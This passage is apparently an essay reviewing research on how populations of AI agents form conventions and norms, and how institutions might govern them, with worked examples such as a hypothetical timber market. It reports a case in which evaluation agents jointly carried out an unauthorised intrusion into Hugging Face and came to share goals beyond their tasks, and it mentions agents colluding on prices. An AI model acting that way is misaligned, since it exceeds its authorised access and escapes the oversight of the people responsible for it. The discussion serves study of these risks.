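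In another test with GPT-5.1, Chen removed the sentence that said the poorest agent would be eliminated. The share of one-round games in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81% to 22%. Chen concludes that naming the victim, rather than the payoffs, drives the behaviour. However, a perfectly rational player might also change its behaviour, because an agent that knows the poorest will be eliminated can safely withhold, while one that knows only that somebody will be eliminated runs a risk by withholding. In three-round games, the agents often worked out the hidden rule after the first elimination, and the rate rose back to 65%.

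*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a broader programme. Its authors include Zhijing Jin and David Guzman Piedrahita, who also worked on *Corrupted by Reasoning* and *CoopEval*. They want researchers to evaluate what they call the "model-in-institution" by varying the resource, the mix of agents, the enforcement method and the ways to repair a breach, as well as the model and the task. They say they are not asking for more punishment.

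They separate a sanction from the functions that make it understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. In the pool game, the sanction is the loss of 7 units. Telling agent 2 which contribution it missed makes the loss understandable. A vote by the principals can make it legitimate, a schedule that starts with a small fine keeps it proportionate, and an appeal with a refund makes it reversible. This distinction affects how to read earlier results such as those in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where agents learn how many punishment tokens they received but not why. A model that ignores such punishment may be indifferent to the loss, or it may not know what it did wrong. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment could impose the same loss with and without telling the model the reason.

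Experiments outside the usual games can also change which rules look useful. Researchers writing in Harvard Business Review simulated AI agents that looked for deals on behalf of companies, and varied four rules taken from platforms for people:

- **Disclosure:** when companies revealed more commercially relevant information, agents were better at setting up viable exchanges. This was the only change that helped consistently.
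- **Autonomy:** giving agents more authority helped mainly at the stage when they had to move from evaluating a deal to committing to it.
- **Reputation:** when agents could see reputations, they were more likely to engage with the other side, propose exploratory meetings and rate opportunities as viable.
- **Structured protocol:** a more rigid sequence of interaction reduced progress in the early and middle stages.

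The researchers conclude that governance designed for people does not carry over to agents unchanged. The protocol result is a reason for caution about running a market through fixed scenes and messages, as electronic institutions do. But agents acted for both sides, so the simulation cannot show that the same protocol works better for people. Progress towards a deal is also an imperfect measure, since a protocol that stopped bad deals early would reduce it too. The reputation result shows whether agents attract partners, but not whether a bad reputation would stop them from cheating.

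### Small games, wording and familiar problems

A laboratory game leaves out much of what makes institutions difficult. The agents know their payoffs exactly, the software records every action correctly, and nobody can sue, bribe the registrar or leave for another platform. A rule that fails under these conditions will probably need changes before it works elsewhere, but success in the game is weaker evidence that a rule will work outside it.

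The results may also depend on how the prompts are worded. When Chen removed dramatic language from the prompts but kept the information the same, the share of games in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell only from 87% to 84%. Replacing a competitive goal with a cooperative one lowered it to 68%. Rehm found a much larger effect. A removal law passed 8% of the time when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when the removal waited for a future crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap. Part of the gap may still be reasonable, since the crisis may never come.

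Models may also have read about the game they are playing. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is one reason their models did best at the prisoner's dilemma. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for signs that models recognise a type of game instead of working through it. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models play a ten-round public goods game with the same returns as the pool game. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

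The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, as theory predicts. Yet they did not defect in the final round when Teo marked it, even though cooperating then could no longer earn cooperation later. Teo infers that the models recall a typical response to each kind of game. This may not apply to stronger models, since models did switch to defecting in the last round in a benchmark by Affonso, which Teo cites. Researchers can reduce the reliance on recall by changing the numbers or disguising the game in a story. *Corrupted by Reasoning* did both with Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, and found largely the same patterns.

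### Predictions and tests

The two positions make different predictions, and experiments have tested some of them better than others.

| Prediction | Position | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will join a group that can sanction them, and cooperate there | Human rules carry over | Llama-3.3-70B did, but o1-mini mostly stayed out |
| Agents told to pursue a payoff will cooperate once a rule makes it pay | Human rules carry over | Contracts recovered 80% of the possible gain, and the governance graph reduced collusion in the Cournot experiment |
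| Reputation will restrain agents less than it restrains people | Human rules depend on human traits | It was the weakest institution in *CoopEval*, though no people played those games |
| Agents will cheat more if they can replace their names cheaply | Human rules depend on human traits | It follows from Gatta and colleagues' model, but none of these experiments varied the price of a name |
| Panels of copies will judge less reliably than mixed panels | Human rules depend on human traits | None of these experiments compared the two |

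The missing test on names would be simple to run. Researchers could put matched groups of agents in the pool game, suspend every agent that withholds, and let it return under a new name for a fee, set between 1 and 12 units for each group. An agent gains 6 units by withholding, so agents that respond only to payoffs should withhold when a new name costs less than 6 and contribute when it costs more. If a group kept contributing when names cost 1 unit, the threat of suspension could not be the reason.

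## Can order among agents be designed, or does it arise unplanned?

Designers usually treat order as something people write down, such as protocols, fines or constitutions. Others expect agents that interact for long enough to form their own conventions, which may fill gaps in the written rules or defeat them. For example, a group that kept contributing without any threat of suspension would be following a practice that nobody had written for it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* cites a similar finding from organisational sociology, that an organisation's formal structure can become detached from what its members do.

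The two views overlap, since even Hayek accepted that deliberately written rules can produce an order nobody planned. They differ on how much of that order a designer can foresee, and on whether the designer can change it once it has formed.

### A name that nobody chose

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Language models played the naming game, in which software repeatedly pairs two agents at random. Each agent chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, including both choices and the points. The prompt mentions only one partner, so no agent has any reason to seek agreement across the group.

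The names were single letters, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. In groups of 24 with ten letters to choose from, the agents settled on one letter whichever of the four tested models they ran on. This took no more than 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, in about as many rounds, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. The result is a convention much like those Lewis described, because any other letter would have worked just as well.

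An example with four agents and two rounds shows how agreement starts. It uses the probabilities Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 when only the letters Q and M were available. With an empty memory, the model chooses M 50.8% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from 50% in 10,000 trials.

In round 1, agent 1 chooses Q and its partner, agent 2, chooses M, so each loses 50 points. Agents 3 and 4 both choose M and gain 100 each. The agents then change partners.

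| Agent | Own choice in round 1 | Partner's choice | Chance of choosing M in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q | M | 95.1% |
| 2 | M | Q | 0.5% |
| 3 and 4 | M | M | 99.0% |

An agent that succeeded keeps its letter, and one that failed switches to its partner's. If agent 1 now meets agent 3, they agree on M with a probability of 0.951 × 0.990, or about 94%. If agent 2 meets agent 4, they will almost certainly fail, because agent 2 has switched to Q and agent 4 uses M. After this round, agents 1 and 3 are almost certain to choose M again. A letter that gains a small lead by luck therefore tends to extend it.

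### A preference that no single agent shows

With Llama 3.1, the letter M won all 40 runs, though chance alone would make Q win about as often. The bias appears in round 3. An agent that has failed once with M and then once with Q returns to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent that failed with Q first and then M returns to Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M in round 3 is 56.3%, and later encounters increase M's lead.

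Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly each convention held. They started groups in full agreement on one letter and included a few committed agents that always used the other. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a convention.

| Model | Runs that ended on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
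|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, so in some cases it was a majority. Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q switched to M without being pushed. The evidence of bias is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

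Baronchelli (2026), one of the experimenters, concludes from such results in *Who governs the swarm?* that someone could inspect every agent and still miss the preference that ends up governing the group. That is true if the inspection only asks agents for their first choice. But the round 3 figures also come from single agents, given a memory of earlier encounters. A designer who tested one agent with every possible memory could simulate the group and predict that it would settle on M.

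This is feasible with two letters, because each encounter can go four ways and an agent that remembers five encounters has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories. With ten letters, each encounter can go 100 ways, and there are ten billion possible full memories. So unplanned order that is predictable in a small game can become practically unpredictable in a slightly larger one. Agents that negotiate in ordinary language have far more than ten options.

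### Repetitions and variations

Later studies support the general pattern but suggest it is less uniform. The follow-up *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found, with four models, that interaction can amplify or override a bias agents already have, or create a new one. According to *Indirect tipping* (2026), the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention depends on the model, the pair of names and the size of the group, though it stabilizes in large populations.

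Who meets whom also matters. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), 16 agents each dealt with only three neighbours. The number of competing conventions shrank, but only a minority of runs reached a single shared one early on. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies larger networks by replacing live models with tables of their responses, which reproduce the live behaviour closely. This close match supports the idea that tests on single agents can predict how a group behaves. But the tables come from four models used in earlier work, so the study does not test newer ones.

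In some versions of the naming game, language models do not follow the rules assumed in theory. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), one agent proposes a word and a language model answers yes or no for the listener. In the classic game, a listener that hears an unfamiliar word adds it to its list. The model sometimes replaced its whole list with the new word, or rejected a word it already used.

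As with the public goods games, critics suspect that the models are recalling their training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the study aimed to see how populations of models behave in an established setting, and did not claim that conventions would emerge under any conditions. Training could explain why agents copy a successful partner, but it less obviously explains which name wins, since groups also developed a bias between random strings of letters and digits. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) questions the method more broadly, calling social simulations with language models emerging but still unreliable because the agents behave inconsistently.

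### Notes that outlive their writers

In the naming game, nothing lasts beyond the five encounters each agent remembers. Conventions could become much harder to change if agents wrote them down for their successors, and *TerraLingua* (2026) lets them do so. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid and need food to survive. Each lives for at most 100 time steps and can reproduce if it has enough energy. Agents can also leave written notes, which the researchers call artefacts. Other agents that reach the same square can read, change, carry off or destroy them.

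In the main version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average, more than 16 full lifetimes, so the later agents never met the first ones but did inherit their notes. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to a protocol for sharing energy, and later to a master plan that drew on other agents' maps of food. The longest chain of notes, each building on an earlier one, averaged 175 notes in this version.

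One note announced an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could activate to transfer 10 units. Notes in this world cannot move energy, so the hub could work only if agents treated the note as a hub and transferred the energy themselves. The hub is close to a pure case of Searle's "X counts as Y".

Late in another exchange, a note ordered all agents to report to a particular square. Others answered with manifestos that called such mandates outdated, and a further order then threatened destruction for collaborating without permission. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), the developers' own account, compares this to early conflicts over governance. The comparison is generous, because language models were trained on many manifestos and can easily produce another. An order also governs a group only if its members act on it, and the notes do not show that they did.

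To test what the notes contributed, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write notes but not see them. These populations lasted longer, at 2,251 steps, but agents wrote 3.3 notes each instead of 5.3, and their communities scored lowest on collective memory and division of labour. Some of this follows from the set-up, since agents can't build on notes they can't see. More surprisingly, norms appeared most often in this version. The researchers suggest that the norms did not last, so agents had to keep recreating them, but a count of norms cannot confirm that.

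The experiment had only five runs per version, and the researchers acknowledge that the Claude models they used to label events can misclassify them. It still shows that design and unplanned order can work at different levels, since the researchers made the notes last but left the agents to decide what to write in them.

A designer's choices can also have unwelcome results. One version combined plentiful food with a longer memory, which the researchers expected to favour survival. Its populations died out after 419 steps on average, and its communities showed more aggression than any others. The food may not be the cause, since the version also lengthened memory, and populations with a longer memory and scarce food also died out early, after 755 steps.

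### When a population has goals of its own

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* opens with a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, meant to work separately in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, developed shared conventions and a division of labour. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face. According to the paper, the agents also came to share objectives beyond their assigned tasks, which raises the question of whether a population can have goals that its members were never given.

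The philosopher Christian List helped to develop a theory of when a group counts as an agent. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, report his three conditions: the group must represent its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, and List considers the Roman Catholic Church one of the oldest surviving group agents. A crowd moving through a square does not meet them, although it may form patterns that nobody in it intended.

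A group can be cleverer than its members without being an agent. List describes a study of multiple-choice exams in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller created a hypothetical student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This student did much better than the average real student, but had no goals.

By these conditions, a group in the naming game is more like the crowd. Each agent is only trying to match its next partner, and nothing in the group represents what the group as a whole is doing. This is true even of Llama 3.1 groups, although their return to M after a disturbance can look like the pursuit of a goal. The communities in *TerraLingua* come closer to meeting the conditions, because they keep shared maps and plans that members use.

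There would be better evidence that a group has an aim if it kept pursuing that aim when its members changed, and found other means when the usual ones failed. Suppose a researcher deleted every note about sharing energy. If the agents stopped sharing, then the sharing had depended on the notes, but if they rebuilt the scheme in a new form and their offspring maintained it, we could reasonably say that the group aims to keep its members fed. The researcher would also have to test single agents in the same position, since language models tend to be cooperative and each agent might have shared energy without the group's influence.

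Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov wrote in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (December 2025) that no software agent yet set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. But agents that start with assigned tasks could still come to share a further aim.

Whether a collection of agents is a crowd or a group agent affects what a designer should do. A designer can redirect a crowd by moving the barriers, but a group agent may find a way around a new rule, as a company does with a new tax. The distinction also affects who is responsible for harm, since a group agent could be liable as a company is. List notes that the law can take a company's assets, but he leaves open what the equivalent would be for AI systems.

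### Rules that arrive late

Designers can accept that agents form their own practices and still defend design. Under Törnberg's principle of adaptation, they should watch for such practices and revise the rules, and he describes institutional design as organising the conditions under which collective abilities develop. The experiments suggest several such conditions, including who meets whom, how much agents remember and whether their records last. Five agents committed to a better convention were enough to convert a group of 24 running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a designer could also use the tipping point, as could anyone else able to add five agents.

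Baronchelli doubts that revision will keep up. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until they listed a biology text at more than $23 million. A biologist noticed because the price was absurd, but an overcharge of 10% might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Baronchelli also sees a problem of authority, which he explains with Hobbes's distinction between an actor and the author who authorises the actor's words. Someone who authorises an agent to buy things is the author of each purchase, but nobody authorised the standard terms that emerge from thousands of purchases, so nobody is in an obvious position to change them.

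Delay also makes correction more expensive. Suppose a designer wants a group in the naming game to use Q, and fines agents for using M. If *s* is the share of other agents that use M, choosing M earns 150*s* − 50 points on average and choosing Q earns 100 − 150*s*. The fine must therefore satisfy

fine > 300*s* − 150.

A fine of more than 30 points is enough to get an agent to stop using M when 60% of the others use it, but the fine has to exceed 150 points once they all do. If the agents played one round a minute, most of the models would settle on a letter within 15 minutes, so a designer who reviewed the rules weekly would need the higher fine. Agents that act from habit and ignore the points might need an even larger fine.

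Unlike legislators, designers of software agents can erase the agents' memories and start again. With Llama 3.1 this would achieve little, because a group with empty memories goes back to M. The designer would also have to change the payoffs or the model, and delete any notes the agents had left. No single designer can do all of that on an open platform where the agents belong to many people.

These arguments favour designers where one organisation runs all the agents and can test them beforehand, and they favour the sceptics on open platforms. To compare the two views more exactly, researchers could give matched Llama 3.1 groups a written rule to use Q, with no fine in some groups and fines of different sizes in others, then reverse the rule after several hundred rounds. The results would support design if the groups kept to Q, switched soon after the rule changed, and behaved as tests on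 single agents had predicted. The case for unplanned order would be stronger if groups drifted to M despite the rule, or if identical groups under the same rule ended up with different practices. Researchers could then repeat the test with agents that leave notes for their successors, and measure how long agents that were never subject to an abolished rule keep following it.

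## Existing norms or better ones, and who decides

A designer who knew how to move a group of agents from one practice to another would still have to choose which practice to aim for. Agents could conform to the norms a community already has, or to the norms it would adopt after reflection or fair agreement. These are often the same, since few people would give up queueing after thinking it over, but they differ when a settled norm is unjust.

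In a hypothetical online timber market, AI agents represent each of 20 traders. The traders have a long-standing norm of refusing to deal with the river families, a small minority, and withdrawing business from anyone who does. Imre, who belongs to a river family, sells good timber cheaply. A trader who bought from him would save 10 units a month but lose 1 unit for each of the other traders who enforced the norm. If all 19 enforced it, the trader would be 9 units a month worse off. No trader would therefore gain by breaking the norm alone, even if all 20 privately disliked it.

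A newcomer now sends an agent to this market to buy timber.

### What the agent should do about Imre

An agent with normative competence would soon discover the exclusion, because the traders enforce it openly. If it followed only local norms, it would ignore Imre's offers. Supporters of learned norms can avoid this result by appealing to a wider community. Hadfield would have the agent look for the authority people consult, so a court ruling against discrimination could override the market's custom. Leibo and colleagues let communities shape their agents only within limits set by the wider society. But if the courts and the wider society also exclude the river families, neither approach gives the agent a reason to deal with Imre.

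Contractualists would ask whether the people burdened by the norm could reasonably reject it, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends this test. Suppose Imre earns 5 a month now and would earn 15 if the traders dealt with him, while Rosa, who sells the same timber, would drop from 20 to 17. Imre can reasonably reject the norm, because exclusion costs him 10 a month and ending it would cost Rosa only 3.

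The answer changes if agreement means mutual benefit, as Levine and colleagues assume in their main account. If the bargain starts with Imre excluded, Rosa would refuse any change that left her worse off. Together they would gain 7 from open trade, and the Nash product is highest when they split this equally, so Imre would have to pay Rosa 6.5 a month for permission to compete with her. A contractualist can avoid this by starting the bargain from a market without boycotts, but that choice already decides the case in Imre's favour.

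Advocates of thick models of value would have the agent ask what the norm is for. If the traders say that river families cheat, they care about honest dealing, and checking each seller's record would protect it better. Edelman and colleagues count a new norm as an improvement if, for example, it corrects an error in the old one or helps a group reach better outcomes reliably. They argue that a preference model can record the abolition of slavery only as a change in what people wanted, whereas a thick model can represent the general principles that made it an improvement. This approach helps when the traders' reason turns out to be false. If some traders instead say that the exclusion is part of who they are, the agent needs a principle that they do not accept.

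If the agent concludes that the norm is unjust, it could buy from Imre, but its principal would lose the other traders' business and may not have agreed to that. The agent could at least tell the principal that the market excludes some sellers and show Imre's offer with the others, since silently leaving Imre off the list would make the choice for the principal. It could also refuse to join boycotts unless the principal takes responsibility for them.

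### Why existing norms might be the safer target

An observer can check whether an agent follows a norm that people enforce, but not what the traders would agree to after ideal reflection. Whoever estimates that agreement therefore has a lot of freedom to reach the answer they hoped for.

A second argument concerns peace. Leibo and colleagues contrast two views of disagreement, using the blogger Scott Alexander's labels. In "mistake theory", people disagree because some of them have reasoned badly or lack information. In "conflict theory", they often disagree because their interests and ways of life differ. Leibo and colleagues favour a version of conflict theory. Opponents in a working legislature, for example, can pass laws together without sharing values because they accept the same procedures. If an AI system treated one side as mistaken, that side might stop accepting those procedures.

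The strongest argument is about the power of AI developers. Suppose one company supplies the agents of 12 of the 20 traders, and an update stops those agents from punishing anyone who deals with Imre. Only eight enforcers remain, so each of the 12 traders now gains 10 − 8 = 2 by buying from him. Each of the other eight faces seven enforcers and gains 10 − 7 = 3. The exclusion would probably collapse within days.

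That would be good for Imre, but the company could also do the reverse. In an open market, it could create a new excluded minority with one update, by having its 12 agents boycott anyone who dealt with some other group. Those 12 traders would each lose 1 by dealing with that group, because each would face 11 enforcers, and the other eight would each lose 2. Leibo and colleagues regard such concentration of power, by people or AI systems, as the basic danger. A rule that agents must follow existing norms would forbid both updates.

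### What existing norms get wrong

The argument from peace gives little protection to people too weak to disturb the peace. Leibo and colleagues hold in *A theory of appropriateness* that a society flourishes only if it keeps the losers of its decisions engaged. That gives the traders a reason to include a large minority that could riot or leave, but a few river families would have little effect by doing either. Likewise, in Hadfield and Weingast's model, a community's rules must benefit the people whose help it needs for its boycotts, but the traders can run their boycotts without Imre.

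A visible norm may also have little real support. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sense of what is appropriate can keep people from talking about politics and so hide how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. Similarly, each of the 20 traders could be enforcing the exclusion because the others seem to believe in it. An agent that learned from their conduct would conclude that the norm had strong support, and it would reinforce the norm if it joined the boycotts.

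AI can also change a norm's effects without changing its content. Suppose that before the traders had agents, Imre approached all 20 traders each month, and each recognised him as a member of a river family 80% of the time. He would have made about four sales a month. Agents that look up every seller in a register would recognise him every time, so he would make none. The custom included no rule about how thoroughly to enforce it, because nobody could have enforced it perfectly.

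Agents may also disadvantage groups that no existing norm mentions. Baronchelli cites an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which assistants built on language models chose between comparable goods, such as consumer products and academic papers. The assistants favoured descriptions written by language models over those written by people, more than human evaluators did. If agents come to screen most offers, sellers who write their own descriptions could lose business without anyone deciding to exclude them. Existing norms against discrimination may not help, since they usually list groups such as religions or ethnic minorities.

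### Can norms improve without a common standard?

Leibo and colleagues, who use the image of a quilt, hold that norms can improve even if people never come to share one set of values. Their paper *A theory of appropriateness* draws on Hayek and others to describe how this could work. Small communities try out different norms, failures stay local, and successes spread as others adopt them voluntarily.

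Suppose a second timber market opens and admits the river families. Some traders join because the timber is cheaper, others because they have always disliked the exclusion, and a few because their church tells them to welcome strangers. They all consider the new market better, though they share no standard for ranking markets. So the claim is right for changes that everyone concerned can endorse for their own reasons. If all the traders privately dislike the exclusion, ending it is such a change.

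The claim fails when some people sincerely prefer the old norm. Rosa loses 3 from open trade, and she may also believe that the custom is right. Anyone who calls its end an improvement then needs a standard that she rejects, such as equal access to trade. Voluntary adoption can't be that standard, because harmful norms such as footbinding spread too. Leibo's group would judge institutions by how well they contain conflict, but an institution that excludes people peacefully could pass that test.

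One of their examples supports a different answer. They cite the US government's enforcement of desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, to show that a society can hold together while many people resent a law. The example does show that, but it also shows a higher authority overriding a local norm in a case much like Imre's. People who call this progress rely on a standard that the segregationists did not share.

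A society that wants to respect disagreement can still keep such interventions small. Leibo and colleagues discuss a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and think that societies must often manage such claims instead of just rejecting them. A couple can usually find another baker, but Imre has no other buyers, largely because traders who are willing to deal with him would face boycotts. A rule could therefore let each trader refuse Imre but forbid traders to punish one another for accepting him. Any trader without a personal objection would then gain 10 by buying from him. The rule would not be enough if most traders objected sincerely, and many legal systems rightly go further and ban the refusals too.

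### Who may decide

Someone needs the authority to make such a rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that failing to agree often does little harm, because many AI systems barely affect outsiders and people lose only the gains from cooperating. In the timber market, however, the exclusion stays in place if people can't agree, so Imre bears nearly all the harm.

Many proposals say that people should keep control over what agents pursue. The traders already have that control, and they use it to exclude Imre. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg adds that human authority over goals must itself be accountable to the people it affects. He distinguishes an institution's effectiveness from its legitimacy. An experiment could show that the agents obeyed the exclusion perfectly, but not whether the traders had any right to impose it. He also draws on the philosopher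 Philip Kitcher, who argues that research priorities should come from informed deliberation about what society needs.

It is hard to decide who counts as affected. If only account holders count, the market can avoid answering to Imre by refusing him an account. In Ostrom's terms, the ban on trading with him is an operational rule, while his lack of a vote follows from a constitutional rule. If the traders lift only the ban, they can restore it next year without his vote. But if everyone affected by timber prices had a vote, every tenant in a wooden house could claim one. A reasonable compromise would be to give a vote to everyone who trades or wants to trade, and a right to complain to anyone the market harms.

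Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, start from the idea that algorithms are institutions, because their rules structure how people deal with one another. AI agents complicate this because they also act. An agent that ranks timber sellers and then buys from the top of its own list both sets the terms of trade and trades on them. The usual remedy is more software, such as systems that register and license agents. They worry that this leaves people less and less to decide, and propose three principles instead:

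- democratic values should guide how developers design agents;
- people should lead the audits of what agents do;
- relations between people and AI systems should preserve human autonomy.

In practice, people would define and record each agent's objectives so that others can trace responsibility to a person. Authority would be spread across many bodies, with room for local experiments. One cited example is Australia's GovAI platform, where public servants test AI tools in controlled settings.

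An auditor would learn little from recorded objectives in the timber market. Each agent's recorded objective might be only "buy sound timber at a low price from accepted sellers", because the agent learned from the other traders whom to accept. The auditor would do better to test results, for example by submitting pairs of offers that are identical except for the seller's name, with one under a river family's name, and comparing how often agents accept each. Researchers have long used matched job applications to test employers for discrimination. Such tests also ease the problem of speed that Almeida and colleagues raise, since an auditor can learn a lot from a few hundred test offers without watching every trade.

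A more basic objection is that democracy alone does not protect minorities. The traders could vote 20 to 0 for the exclusion, and even if five river families could vote, they would lose 20 to 5. The proposal needs rights that no local majority can vote away and a body outside the market to enforce them.

### Dividing the power

Baronchelli asks who should govern when agents belong to many different owners. Hobbes would have appointed a single sovereign, but Baronchelli thinks we are more likely to get a handful of platforms, each tightly controlling its own agents and unable to settle disputes with the others. If Imre lists his timber on one platform and buyers' agents on another refuse it, the first platform can say that the refusals happened elsewhere, and the second can say that he isn't its customer.

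He prefers to divide powers among different institutions, as he finds markets do. A stock exchange, for instance, writes trading rules, while a clearing house settles trades, a regulator investigates abuse and courts award damages. In the timber market, the platform could write the rules on bids and payment, an independent auditor could run the paired tests, and a tribunal could hear complaints. A legislature could prohibit boycotts in every market, so that traders couldn't escape the ban by moving to another market.

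Hobbes objected that divided powers destroy each other, because when they disagree, somebody must have the last word, and whoever has it is the real sovereign. Modern constitutions suggest that he was too pessimistic, since they can give different bodies the last word on different questions, such as a court on guilt and a parliament on taxes. Someone must still settle which body a question belongs to, and the arrangement is slower than a single ruler. For agents that trade within milliseconds, the auditor or tribunal might need power to suspend a rule temporarily while the slower bodies decide.

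Dividing power also makes it harder for the company with 12 agents to remake the market, but only if the bodies that share it are independent. An auditor who used the company's model to judge the company's agents might miss faults that the model and the agents have in common.

### When other people's agents cause the harm

Imre is not a party to any of the trades that exclude him. The three proposals leave him in different positions.

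| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who can contest them | What Imre could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg | People with legitimate authority set goals and limits, and agents choose the methods | The people affected in principle; in the example of a journal, operators can appeal decisions | Trace an agent to its operator, if he can see the records |
| Almeida and colleagues | People, through national laws and many local bodies | The public, through audits and participation | Use recorded objectives to find who is responsible, but with no set procedure for compensation |
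| Baronchelli | Several institutions with different powers | It depends on how they divide those powers | Appeal to a body that can correct the result, if one exists |

To use any of these, Imre first has to know he has lost something. Anthropic's Project Deal, which Baronchelli describes, suggests that people often don't notice such losses. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In some runs, each employee was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Those who had Opus got better prices. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with weaker agents rated their deals as almost exactly as fair as people with stronger ones did, because they couldn't see what they might have got. Imre would know even less, since he would see no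 deal. An auditor who published the results of paired tests would give him evidence he couldn't collect himself.

He then needs someone to hold responsible, but the agents may never have agreed to exclude him. Prices can also rise without an agreement, as two studies cited by Baronchelli show. Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning algorithms in a simulated market came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models, and small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose. A customer who overpaid would have no agreement to point to in court. Franklin and Rachman note that laws address individuals and organisations, and a loose swarm of agents is neither.

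The law could instead make the platform responsible for patterns visible in its own records. The platform can see refusals across the whole market, which no single trader can, and it can change the rules. Being responsible would give it a reason to look for exclusion before Imre complains. But it might also impose bland, restrictive rules to avoid liability, which would limit the variety that Leibo's group wants to protect.

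The agents that *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes are the hardest to trace. They run on blockchains and other decentralised infrastructure, hold their own cryptographic keys, manage digital assets, and can keep running without permission from any single human authority. If one of them cheated Imre, he might find no operator to sue. Many countries have a similar problem with hit-and-run drivers, and they pay the victims from a fund that insurers finance. A market could do the same. If one trade in 500 caused an untraceable loss of 100 units, a fee of 0.2 units per trade would cover the losses.

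Such a fund is better suited to occasional fraud than to exclusion. It could replace the 10 a month that Imre loses, but every trader would then pay a small fee to keep a minority out. Imre would also need a tribunal that could order the traders to stop punishing anyone who buys from him.
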